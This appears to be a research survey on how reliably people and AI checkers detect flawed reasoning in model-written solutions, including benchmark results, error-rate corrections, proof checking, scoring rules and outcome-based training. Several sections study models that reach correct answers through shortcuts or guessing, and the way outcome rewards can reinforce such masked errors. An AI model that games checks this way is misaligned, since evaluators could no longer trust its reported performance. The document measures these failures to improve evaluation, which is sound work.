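Before labelling their physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently checked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. But they named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counts as a match.

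The 86% agreement is less impressive because two annotators would often agree even if they guessed. In the full dataset, 45% of the solutions contain an error. If the pilot had a similar share, two annotators who each flagged 45% of solutions at random would agree about half the time.

Annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. For example, a solver might try conservation of energy in step 3, notice that friction rules it out, and switch to Newton's laws in step 4. One annotator may consider step 3 a mistake and another a reasonable attempt. Yeadon's team therefore decided to penalise only false statements made along the way.

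It can also be unclear where an error begins. The team's instructions describe a solution that drops an object from height 2R instead of the R given in the question, then uses 2R consistently. A later step uses a wrong displacement that determines the numerical answer. Many teachers would point to the later step, but under the team's rules the error begins at the earlier one.

Sorting errors into types worked even less well. In the pilot, three quarters of the labels for error type fell into two categories, so the team dropped that question. In Ren and colleagues' study, when an expert and the first AI auditor both saw a shortcut in a solution, they agreed on its type only 48% of the time. Breakdowns by type are therefore less reliable than totals.

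People also agree less often as problems get harder. In Zheng and colleagues' dataset, the first three experts agreed on 67% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems, compared with 48% for the hardest olympiad problems. The experts said they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng's team gave them the reference solutions.

Discussion can raise agreement among annotators. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check each of several thousand solutions to science and logic questions. When the annotators disagreed, they read each other's objections and could change their verdicts, in up to two rounds. After this, all three named the same step (or no step) in 72% to 92% of the solutions that the team kept, depending on the subject. These figures include agreement reached through discussion, so they don't show how often people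 would agree independently. A confident annotator may also persuade two others who were right.

### Models approve bad solutions to problems they can solve

An AI checker can judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This catches errors that lead to a wrong answer, but it would miss errors in a solution that still reaches the right one. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") to measure how often this happens.

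They took problems from grade-school and competition mathematics and damaged either the solution or the question, always keeping the original answer. One problem is about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry first stops after 20 miles, and his second stop is 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? A sound solution says that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop, and 40 − 15 = 25. Applied to this problem, the four kinds of damage would look like this:

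- **Missing step:** The solution says that 40 miles remain, then states that the answer is 25.
- **Shuffled steps:** It subtracts 15 from 40 before working out where the 40 comes from.
- **Missing premise:** The question no longer mentions the 15 miles, but the solution uses them anyway.
- **Circular reasoning:** It declares that the distance must be 25 because only 25 is consistent with the trip.

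The dataset has 1,001 such solutions. Nine reasoning models graded them on a scale from 0 to 3, with 3 only for flawless solutions. The researchers also recruited 195 people in the United States, who graded solutions to a smaller set of grade-school problems under the same instructions.

| Grader | Flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
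| Human participants | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions when the final answer was also wrong. So even the best grader, Claude Fable 5, did at least 14 percentage points worse when the answer was right. People did only about 6 points worse, dropping from 80.3% to 74.5%.

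People also refused full marks to 17% of the sound solutions, whereas no model refused more than 9.5%. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were therefore better than the human participants at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, even though the models' set included harder problems. The human result mainly shows that a correct answer had little influence on how strictly people graded.

Some of the flaws, such as missing steps, are debatable. All the models did poorly at finding missing steps, and people were close to chance. When DeepSeek-R1 graded the bike solution, it wrote that the student must have subtracted the 15 miles "internally" and that the omission was minor. Many teachers would agree. The grading instructions did penalise "logical leaps". One of their six worked examples also leaves out a step, but the stated reason for its low grade is that the student invented premises. Under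 the rules Yeadon's team used, the bike solution's omission isn't an error.

Circular solutions can be debatable too. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution includes invented principles, but it also states that 20 is the only number that gives 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, judging the reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The solution doesn't include that equation or show how to find 20, but the statement about 20 does contain a valid check.

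The overall approval rates therefore depend on accepting a strict standard. The comparison between solutions with right and wrong answers is also imperfect, because those with wrong answers contained different kinds of errors, such as miscalculations, that may be easier to spot.

Models trained to check steps have the same weakness. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. Sun, Yeo and colleagues found that one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

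The training data may be partly responsible. To avoid paying annotators, developers often have a language model continue a solution from each step many times, then rate the step by how many continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can recover from a gap or mistake, so a bad step may get a good rating.

### Does the correct answer cause the approval?

Two further experiments examined the internal states of openly available models. In the first, Sun, Yeo and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether a solution was sound. They trained it on cases the model had graded correctly. On new cases of this kind, the probe was right about 89% of the time for GPT-oss-20B. On flawed solutions the model had graded as sound, it was right less than half the time.

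The researchers conclude that the correct answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning, but the result has a simpler explanation. The model's verdict was correct in every case the probe learned from, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the truth. It would then fail when the verdict was wrong. A second probe, which also trained on cases where the verdict was wrong, still did little better than chance on them. That is better evidence that the model had no easily readable sign of the flaw when it finished reading the solution.

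The second experiment changed the model's internal state directly, a technique called *patching*. The researchers took flawed solutions that the model had approved and copied each one, raising the answer by one. They recorded the model's internal state as it read the wrong answer, then inserted that state while the model read the original solution. The model then processed the original solution as if its answer were wrong, even though the text still had the right answer.

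Changing only the final answer, from right to wrong, turned approval into rejection in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The correct answer was therefore one cause of the approval. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models then noticed the flawed step, because a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer whatever it thinks of the reasoning.

### Telling the checker the answer

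Researchers who use a language model to check steps often give it the reference answer, hoping to improve its checking. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps. They had eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, look for errors in the 237 physics solutions, first without the answer and then with an answer they described as known to be correct. They also warned the models that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

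The checkers' average *balanced accuracy* rose from 64% to 80% when they had the answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that guesses gets 50%.

Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, of which the checkers flagged 30 percentage points more. Among the 24 masked errors, the share they flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3). So there is no evidence that the answer helped the checkers find masked errors, and too little data to say that it hurt.

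The average doesn't show this because most flawed solutions, 83 of the 107 in this dataset, have wrong answers. A program that ignores the reasoning and flags every solution whose final answer differs from the reference would catch those 83 (78%) and pass all 130 sound solutions (100%), for a balanced accuracy of 89%. That is higher than Claude Fable 5's 84% without the answer, even though the program can't find any masked errors.

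On solutions with correct answers alone, the checkers' average balanced accuracy was 59% without the reference answer and 60% with it. These are the relevant figures for measuring a masked-error rate, and they are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. However, the averages include several weak models, and most of the 24 errors were harmless slips that are easy to overlook.

Yeadon's team then gave seven of the eight models the same solutions with false information about the correct answer. For 82 solutions with errors and wrong answers, the instructions presented the solution's own wrong answer as correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer.

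When given the false answer, checkers even missed errors they had found without it. In 177 cases, a checker given no answer had identified the exact step that was wrong. Checkers passed 55% of these solutions when given the false answer, compared with only 1% when given the true one.

Better checkers also flagged fewer of these solutions when given the false answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% without an answer and 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84% to 27%.

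When the instructions instead presented a wrong answer as correct for a sound solution, the checkers flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution, where the annotators had found no fault, rather than only reporting that the answers differed.

A checker can reasonably use a trustworthy answer key, since a solution with a wrong answer almost certainly has an error somewhere. But an evaluator can mistake the checker's use of the key for skill at checking reasoning. Answer keys can also be wrong by accident, as some in the physics set were, and a checker with a wrong key would tend to approve any solution with the same mistake.

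### Current scores for checkers

ProcessBench, the dataset that Zheng and colleagues built from mathematics solutions, has become a standard test of checkers. The checker must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy on flawed solutions (A) and on sound ones (B):

F1 = 2AB ÷ (A + B)

A checker that locates the wrong step in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of sound ones scores 72, the harmonic mean of the two rates. A checker that passes every solution scores 0 because it locates no wrong steps.

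*LSR-Ben* reports scores for more recent models on ProcessBench and on its own science and logic questions. The three general-purpose models in this table reasoned at length before answering, and the last model is a process reward model.

| Checker | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
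| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |

A checker that does well in mathematics can therefore be much worse elsewhere, especially if it trained only on mathematics.

The mathematics scores also seem to have stopped rising. In 2024, Zheng's team reported 87.9 for o1-mini, a small OpenAI model far weaker at most tasks than any of the three general-purpose models here. The two studies ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little, but one would expect two years of progress to raise the scores noticeably.

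One possible reason is that the human labels miss some errors, which limits the score. When GPT-5.5 answered without long reasoning, it placed the error at an earlier step than the annotators did in 42% of flawed LSR-Ben solutions. *LSR-Ben* treats this as a tendency to flag too many errors. But some of those earlier steps may be wrong, in which case the benchmark penalises the model for finding an error that the annotators missed. Someone would have to review the disputed steps to find out.

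ProcessBench is also a limited test of how well checkers find masked errors, because only 521 of its 2,221 flawed solutions (23%) have correct answers. A checker that solves the problem correctly can tell from the final answer alone that each of the other 1,700 contains an error. It still has to find the wrong step, but it can keep searching if a first pass finds nothing.

In an older paper on mathematics, from 2025, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at identifying flawed solutions with correct answers, so the team relied on human annotators.

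Checking gets harder when the checker has to redo the work. One solution in Ren and colleagues' study included the claim that exhaustive checking had shown a number to be prime, although the number equals 23² × 1,867. An expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, but the AI auditor accepted the claim. Ren's team say the auditor tended to judge whether a text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the important steps. Their final panel of AI judges found 76% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

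### Correcting a rate for the checker's mistakes

If a checker's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Two numbers are needed. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound solutions that it flags. The share it flags overall is then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

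Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

Ren's study provides the numbers for a worked example. The panel flagged 63 of 103 solutions that experts had labelled as shortcuts, a sensitivity of 61%. It also flagged 32 of 190 that experts considered clean, a false-alarm rate of 17%. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the panel flagged about 21% of correct answers. Ren's team did not apply this formula to their panel, so the result is a new calculation from their figures:

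(0.21 − 0.17) ÷ (0.61 − 0.17) = 0.09

On these assumptions, only about 9% of the correct answers came from shortcuts. Out of 1,000 correct answers, the panel would flag 55 of the 90 shortcuts and 155 of the 910 clean answers. It would therefore flag 210 answers, or 21%, but nearly three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

Ren's team call their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed more shortcuts (40) than it falsely flagged (32). But which mistake is more common depends on how many shortcuts there are to miss. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a break-even rate:

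false-alarm rate ÷ (1 − sensitivity + false-alarm rate) = 0.17 ÷ 0.56 = 30%

The panel undercounts shortcuts if their true rate is above 30% and overcounts them if it is below. It undercounted in Ren's expert sample, where 35% of the solutions were shortcuts, but the same error rates would make it overcount for a model that took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the checker falsely flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

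For the lower bound to hold at an observed rate of 21%, the false-alarm rate must be well below 17%, and it probably is. On easy problems, the panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher. It also flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 11.0% of Kimi-K3's. A false-alarm rate of 17% would make the corrected rates for both models negative, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. Here, it is more likely that the 17% doesn't apply to these solutions.

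The way Ren's team chose the expert sample also suggests that the true false-alarm rate is lower. Shortcuts are unevenly spread, so the team used an earlier AI auditor to find enough of them. They picked 107 solutions it had flagged and 193 it had passed, a higher share of flagged solutions than in the full collection. Clean solutions that the auditor flagged are likely to look suspicious to the panel too, and the sample has too many of them, which makes the false-alarm rate look too high. Sensitivity also looks too high, because the sample has too few of the shortcuts that the auditor missed.

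For the earlier auditor, Ren's team used a different correction that avoids this problem. Experts found shortcuts in 63% of the solutions the auditor had flagged and 21% of those it had passed. These shares don't depend on how many flagged or passed solutions the team picked. If the auditor flags 210 of 1,000 solutions, about 131 of the flagged solutions and about 164 of the other 790 contain shortcuts, so the true rate is about 30%.

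An observed 21% could mean 9% or 30%, depending on the method. The method that gives 30% suits the way the sample was chosen and supports the claim of a lower bound. It also implies that the auditor's false-alarm rate would be about 11% in ordinary use, compared with 21% in the expert sample.

The 30% is not a reliable estimate for the final panel, though, because it comes from an older checker and covers all solutions, not just those with correct answers. Only one expert labelled each solution, so a disagreement counts as the checker's mistake even if another expert would have agreed with the checker. The correction also made the largest difference where the auditor was least reliable. In chemistry, where the auditor agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance would predict, the correction raised the estimate from 21% to 38%, compared with 31% to 37% in mathematics.

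A correction is even riskier for comparing models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that mistakes in the error rates have a larger effect as the checker gets worse, because the formula divides by the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For Ren's panel the gap is 0.44, which slightly more than doubles an error in the observed rate. For the average checker in Yeadon's experiment, on solutions with correct answers, the gap is about 0.17, which multiplies such an error by almost six.

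The gap can also differ between the models being compared. In one of Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, and the gap was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using a single set of error rates for two models can make the more accurate one appear worse, with a confidence interval that seems to leave no doubt.

Ren's comparison of eleven models may have the same problem. All the solutions in the expert sample came from the three models that also served as judges, and a solution from one of these models was flagged only if both of the other judges agreed. The rule for the other eight models was looser, which makes both correct and incorrect flags more likely, and nobody has measured the panel's error rates for those models.

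### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a computer program can check a proof without anyone having to judge what counts as a wrong step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and previously checked results.

Lean would reject the baker solution with the two cancelling mistakes at its first line, because 7 × 8 = 54 is false. It would also reject a missing argument. A solver who finds that a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for C = 2 when a = b = 1 can't get Lean to accept the general claim without proving it for all positive a and b. An accepted proof therefore can't contain a masked error in the sense of an invalid inference. (A Lean file can contain a placeholder for a missing proof or assume an extra axiom, but Lean can list both.)

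Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 3 is the only solution to x − 3 = 0. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 1 − 3 as 0. If the translator declares x to be a natural number, Lean will accept a proof that 1 is also a solution. Every step in that proof is valid, but the theorem uses a different subtraction from the one the author intended.

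A contradictory condition has a similar effect. If a translator accidentally requires x to be both greater than 5 and less than 2, any claim about x can be proved, because no such x exists. To catch such errors, someone who understands both the mathematics and the code has to compare the formal statement with the original.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is usually much less work than checking its proof, since the statement may take a few lines and the proof thousands. But it requires the kind of judgement that the proof checker was supposed to replace, and the statement may rely on many definitions that also need checking. In 2025, Wang and colleagues described translation into formal language as a significant obstacle to wider use.

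The written explanation of a proof can be wrong even when the proof checker Lean has accepted the proof, because Lean checks only the code. For example, a manuscript might include a correct Lean proof of its theorem but give a faulty argument for one step in English.

A proof checker also allows shortcuts. It would accept the six consecutive primes from Ren's study once it confirmed that they are prime, consecutive and have the right product.

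Most of the other tasks have no formal version to check. A program can compare a label path with a taxonomy or a quoted price with a database, but it can't prove that an agent treated a customer fairly or that one advertisement is better than another.

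## Scoring rules and task designs that expose the gap

When no proof checker can verify a step, evaluators must rely on imperfect verdicts. The rule they use to combine those verdicts into a score can by itself change which of two systems looks better.

### Four scores for the same ten traces

Suppose systems A and B each attempt the same five problems. Every solution has four steps, and a reliable checker marks each step.

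| Problem | A's answer | A's correct steps | B's answer | B's correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 | Right | 4 |
| 2 | Right | 3 | Right | 4 |
| 3 | Right | 3 | Right | 4 |
| 4 | Right | 3 | Wrong | 1 |
| 5 | Wrong | 3 | Wrong | 1 |

The partial-credit rule, one of four scoring methods, gives 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 point for 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 correct steps, respectively.

| Score | A | B |
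|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 80% | 60% |
| Average step score | 80% | 70% |
| Partial credit | 60% | 64% |
| Gated score | 20% | 60% |

Three of A's four right answers follow reasoning that contains a wrong step, while B either solves a problem soundly or gets almost all of it wrong. A does better on the first two scores, and B does better on the other two.

The partial-credit rule comes from Vietnam's national school-leaving exam. Since 2025, some of its questions have asked candidates to judge four statements true or false. The fourth correct judgment is worth as much as the first three together, so the rule is stricter than averaging the four judgments but more lenient than giving credit only when all four are correct.

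*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to eight models and found that it can reverse two models' order. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of the statements correctly and Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6%, but Qwen earned slightly more points per question (0.884 against 0.881) because its mistakes were more concentrated in the same questions. On the 2025 history exam, Qwen ranks at the 77th percentile of human candidates under the official rule, but would rank at the 90th with proportional credit.

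The rule can also reward luck. On one biology exam, Qwen judged 11 of 16 statements correctly. Repeating a fixed pattern of four answers for every question, without reading the exam, also got 11 right. The pattern earned 2.35 points and Qwen earned 1.75, because the pattern happened to get every statement right in two questions, while Qwen got two or three right in each question. Tossing a coin for each statement would average 50% on the step score, 31% with partial credit and 6% with a gate.

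### Averages forgive too much, and gates too little

One wrong step in a 50-step solution lowers the average step score only to 98%, even if it makes the final answer wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) scored the steps of 50 model-written solutions to grade-school problems. Eight solutions (16%) had a wrong final answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed.

Averaging accounts for only two of the eight cases. In the other six, every step passed Emadi's check, a rough automatic test of whether the calculations were numerically consistent. The check can't detect a solution that sets up the wrong problem or copies out the wrong final number, so he calls the result illustrative. The six cases still show why a gated score should also require the right answer. As Cai and colleagues point out, every step can look reasonable on its own while the solution as a whole fails.

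A strict gate has the opposite fault of penalizing long solutions. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct, only 61% of 50-step solutions pass. A model that writes out every step can therefore score worse than one that merges steps, even if they reason equally well. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would also fail 39% of flawless 50-step solutions.

Errors may not be independent, though. Suppose every solution has 50 steps and 1% of all steps are wrong, but each flawed solution contains five wrong steps. Then 10% of the solutions are flawed, and 90% pass the gate. So an evaluator can't calculate a gated score from average step accuracy alone.

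One remedy is to make credit depend on a few important conditions instead of every line. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated doctors, lowers the grade for a diagnosis if the treatment plan departs seriously from accepted strategy. This condition changed the strict verdict on 127 of 2,520 outputs (5%). Under Cao's six conditions for customer-service agents, 27% to 78% of successes no longer counted, depending on the model and task.

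*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer unless a critic finds a flaw that a judge can confirm. The judge then has to check only one narrow claim, such as whether 7 × 8 is 54. However, a flawed answer can pass if the critic isn't good enough to find the flaw or runs out of time.

### Changing the task

Evaluators can also change the task itself, so that unsound work earns credit less often or is easier to spot.

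| Change | What it helps expose | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers instead of options | Guessing by elimination | Many questions need rewriting | Graders may reject correct answers in unexpected wording |
| Answers that are hard to guess | Lucky guesses | Expert time | Misses errors that cancel |
| Required proofs | Missing arguments | Expert grading or formal proofs | Graders disagree about how much detail is enough |
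| Rubrics for intermediate results | Specific wrong values | A new rubric for every problem | Can penalise a valid alternative method |
| Separate questions for sub-steps | Where a solution breaks down | More questions to write and grade | Gives away part of the plan |
| Permission to abstain | Guesses by a model that knows it is stuck | Very little | Can discourage sound attempts |

**Open answers.** In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without that training and about 10% for random guessing. These figures measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, but a model that can see the question may not rely on that information.

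Chandak's team then removed the options and had a language model compare each reply with the reference answer. Scores on the hardest GPQA science questions fell by more than 20%, and several models changed rank. The new format cost no more to run, because models write longer responses when given options. But the team had to drop more than half of the questions from the two tests, since many were too vague without the options or had several correct answers.

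Grading can cause some of the drop in a comparison like this. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) warns that a model may identify the right event in a video but lose credit for describing it in different words from the reference answer.

A model that uses the answer options is sometimes reasoning rather than taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes an item with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink is guessing, but one that infers from the options that the question must be about recycling has more or less answered it.

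An easier change is to show the options only after the model has reasoned about the question. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to open-answer performance when the options came after the reasoning. This order is hard to enforce with reasoning models, which start reasoning again when they see the options. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" sometimes reduced the advantage of seeing the options, but making the wrong options harder didn't reliably do so.

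**Answers that are hard to guess.** *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 research-level physics problems. Many results in physics are familiar values such as 0, ½ or π, which are easy to guess, so the contributors chose quantities that depend on the details of the system, with long decimals or complicated formulas as answers. Where they needed yes-or-no questions, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right. Random guessing would get five such questions right about 3% of the time. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average.

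A solver may be able to skip the middle searches in a question meant to require several. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) tells question writers to test whether the first and last clues alone lead to the answer.

In the inequality problems, a model could find the right constant without proving anything. Requiring the proof as well would reveal when this happens. The *Benchmarks in Leipzig* guidelines instead exclude proofs as answers and call for results that a reader couldn't realistically guess in several tries. This makes grading much easier but leaves the derivation unchecked.

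**Rubrics.** A rubric for the baker problem might require the values 56, 36 and 18, which would catch the solution that wrote 7 × 8 = 54. But it would also penalize a sound solution that halves both numbers first and calculates 28 − 10 = 18, because that solution never mentions 36.

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) tries to avoid this problem in physics research tasks. Experts supervised the rubrics, but agents don't have to follow the published study's method. The researchers reproduced every source result by hand before including it, so this design takes a lot of work.

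Scoring steps against a rubric also requires deciding when a step matches. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) chose a cut-off for each AI judge by comparing its match scores with human verdicts. The cut-off was 0.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, so a score of 0.8 counts as a match if it comes from GPT-5.4 Mini but not if it comes from Qwen3-8B.

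Zhu and colleagues also split their problems into 190 smaller questions and asked them in order, once with the model's own earlier answers as context and once with the correct ones. GPT-5, now an old model, got 15.3% right with its own answers and 20.0% with the correct ones, so some of its later failures probably came from earlier mistakes. As with HCA, correct answers to separate questions don't show that the model would use those steps in a single solution.

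If checking every step is impractical, an evaluator can check a few points along the way. Emadi proves that spacing these checks evenly is best for tracing failures back to a step, provided that information about an error fades at the same rate throughout. But errors can cancel out between two checkpoints. In the baker problem, a check on the 36 would miss both wrong lines.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

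Ren and colleagues tested whether an instruction could discourage shortcuts. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, first with an ordinary prompt and then with four instructions. All four instructions let the model abstain if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

| Instruction | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Abstained |
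|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explains the grading rule and allows legitimate searches | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Requires showing that the answer is necessary or unique | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Requires a plan in advance and labels for guessed steps | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren's team conclude that the ordinary score was inflated. With the strictest instruction (the last row), reported accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but the shortcut-free score fell by only 3.4 points. The team argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached through shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have raised the shortcut-free score. Gemini fits this explanation best, since its shortcut-free score barely changed (from 43.2% to 42.6%).

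But the 3.4 points are about two fifths of the total drop, so the instruction also suppressed much sound work. Claude Opus 4.7's shortcut-free score fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. In physics, where few correct answers had relied on shortcuts, the three models' score fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Ren's team acknowledge this loss.

The strictest instruction also did little to make the models abstain on the problems they would have answered wrongly. Of the problems they still attempted, they got 43% right, hardly more than the 41.5% they got right with the ordinary prompt. With the instruction that explained the grading rule, they got 46% right.

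That milder instruction seems the better choice because it reduced shortcuts from 22.3% to 12.6% of all solutions without lowering the shortcut-free score. On competition-level mathematics, the instruction to show that the answer was necessary or unique raised the shortcut-free score from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes find a derivation when prompted this way.

For all these shortcut-free scores, Ren's team based the instructions and the judges on the same expert labels, so the instructions may have led models to write in a style the judges accept without changing how the models found the answer.

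### How much a sampled audit can establish

An evaluator who can't check every trace can check a random sample of those with correct answers. If an audit of 150 traces finds no flaws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the masked-error rate is below about 2%, because at a 2% rate the audit would find no flaws only about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). For n traces with no flaws, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, which gives 10% for 30 traces and 1% for 300.

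If the audit does find flaws, a rough 95% interval for the rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of flawed traces in the sample and n is the sample size. For the 24 flawed solutions among Yeadon's 154 correct answers, the formula gives a range of about 10% to 21%.

Comparing two systems takes much larger samples. An evaluator would need to check about 700 correct answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between masked-error rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

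These calculations assume that the traces are independent. Yeadon's solutions came from three models that answered the same 79 questions, so some of them may share mistakes, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. Emadi gives a standard formula for the number of independent attempts that W correlated attempts at one problem are worth:

effective attempts = W ÷ (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

In his test on grade-school problems, the correlation ρ between the outcomes of repeated attempts was about 0.49. If reasoning flaws were equally correlated, 150 traces made up of three attempts at each of 50 problems would be equivalent to only about 76 independent traces. Finding no flaws in them would put the flaw rate below about 4%, rather than the 2% that 150 independent traces would give. Even an unlimited number of attempts at one problem would be equivalent to only about two independent traces, so sampling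 more problems is better than repeating attempts.

The checker's mistakes widen the range further. If it detects only 60% of flaws and flags none in a sample of 150 independent traces, the upper limit on the share of flawed traces is about 3.3%.

### When an outcome score is enough

An outcome score is enough when a program can verify the result and nobody will reuse the work that produced it. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) uses the example of a counterexample to a conjecture, which either has the claimed properties or doesn't. Outcome scores are rarely enough for agents, because their actions matter as well as the result.

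Checking the final answer is also enough for questions that test memory. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions as shortcuts, even though those questions were meant to be answered from memory. They advise against using the audit on such questions.

For other tasks, a small audit can show whether closer checking is worthwhile. If two models' scores are ten points apart and both have an audited masked-error rate below 2%, reading every trace won't change which one is ahead. Harder problems, a different answer format or a new model can change the rate, so each needs a new audit.

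## Whether training on outcomes widens the gap

Much of the training used to develop a new model from an existing one uses an outcome score as its reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely. The program doesn't check the steps, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite an error earns the same reward as a sound one.

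Training on outcomes could teach a model to reason badly, because it rewards right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. But sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often, so it earns the reward more often. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. Thirty use sound reasoning, and all of them reach the right answer. The other 70 use unsound reasoning, and 14 of them (20%) reach the right answer.

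A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.44. A common training method reinforces each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the average. Each sound attempt gets +0.56, and so does each of the 14 masked errors. The 56 failures get −0.44 each, so the 70 unsound attempts average −0.24. Training therefore encourages the masked errors, even though it discourages unsound reasoning on average.

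The long-run effect depends on where the 14 masked errors came from. A simpler training method keeps only the attempts with right answers and trains the model to imitate them. Assume that after each round the model uses each solution method exactly as often as it appeared among those attempts.

| Source of the 14 masked errors | Masked-error rate at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
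|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts with a faulty method that works 70% of the time | 32% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 14 attempts that recall the answer, which always works | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

In the first row, the faulty method sometimes fails, so it becomes less common relative to sound reasoning every round. In the second row, all the failures disappear after one round and every attempt earns the full reward, so further training corrects nothing. The masked-error rate is unchanged, but masked errors have grown from 14% of all attempts to 32%. If sound reasoning sometimes gave a wrong answer, recall would become more common relative to it every round.

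### What the theory assumes

Wen and colleagues turn the argument for sound reasoning into a theorem. As before, c is the chance that an attempt is sound, α the chance that a sound attempt gives the right answer, and g the chance that an unsound one does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average push that training gives each kind of attempt is:

sound attempts: (1 − c)(α − g) ÷ σ

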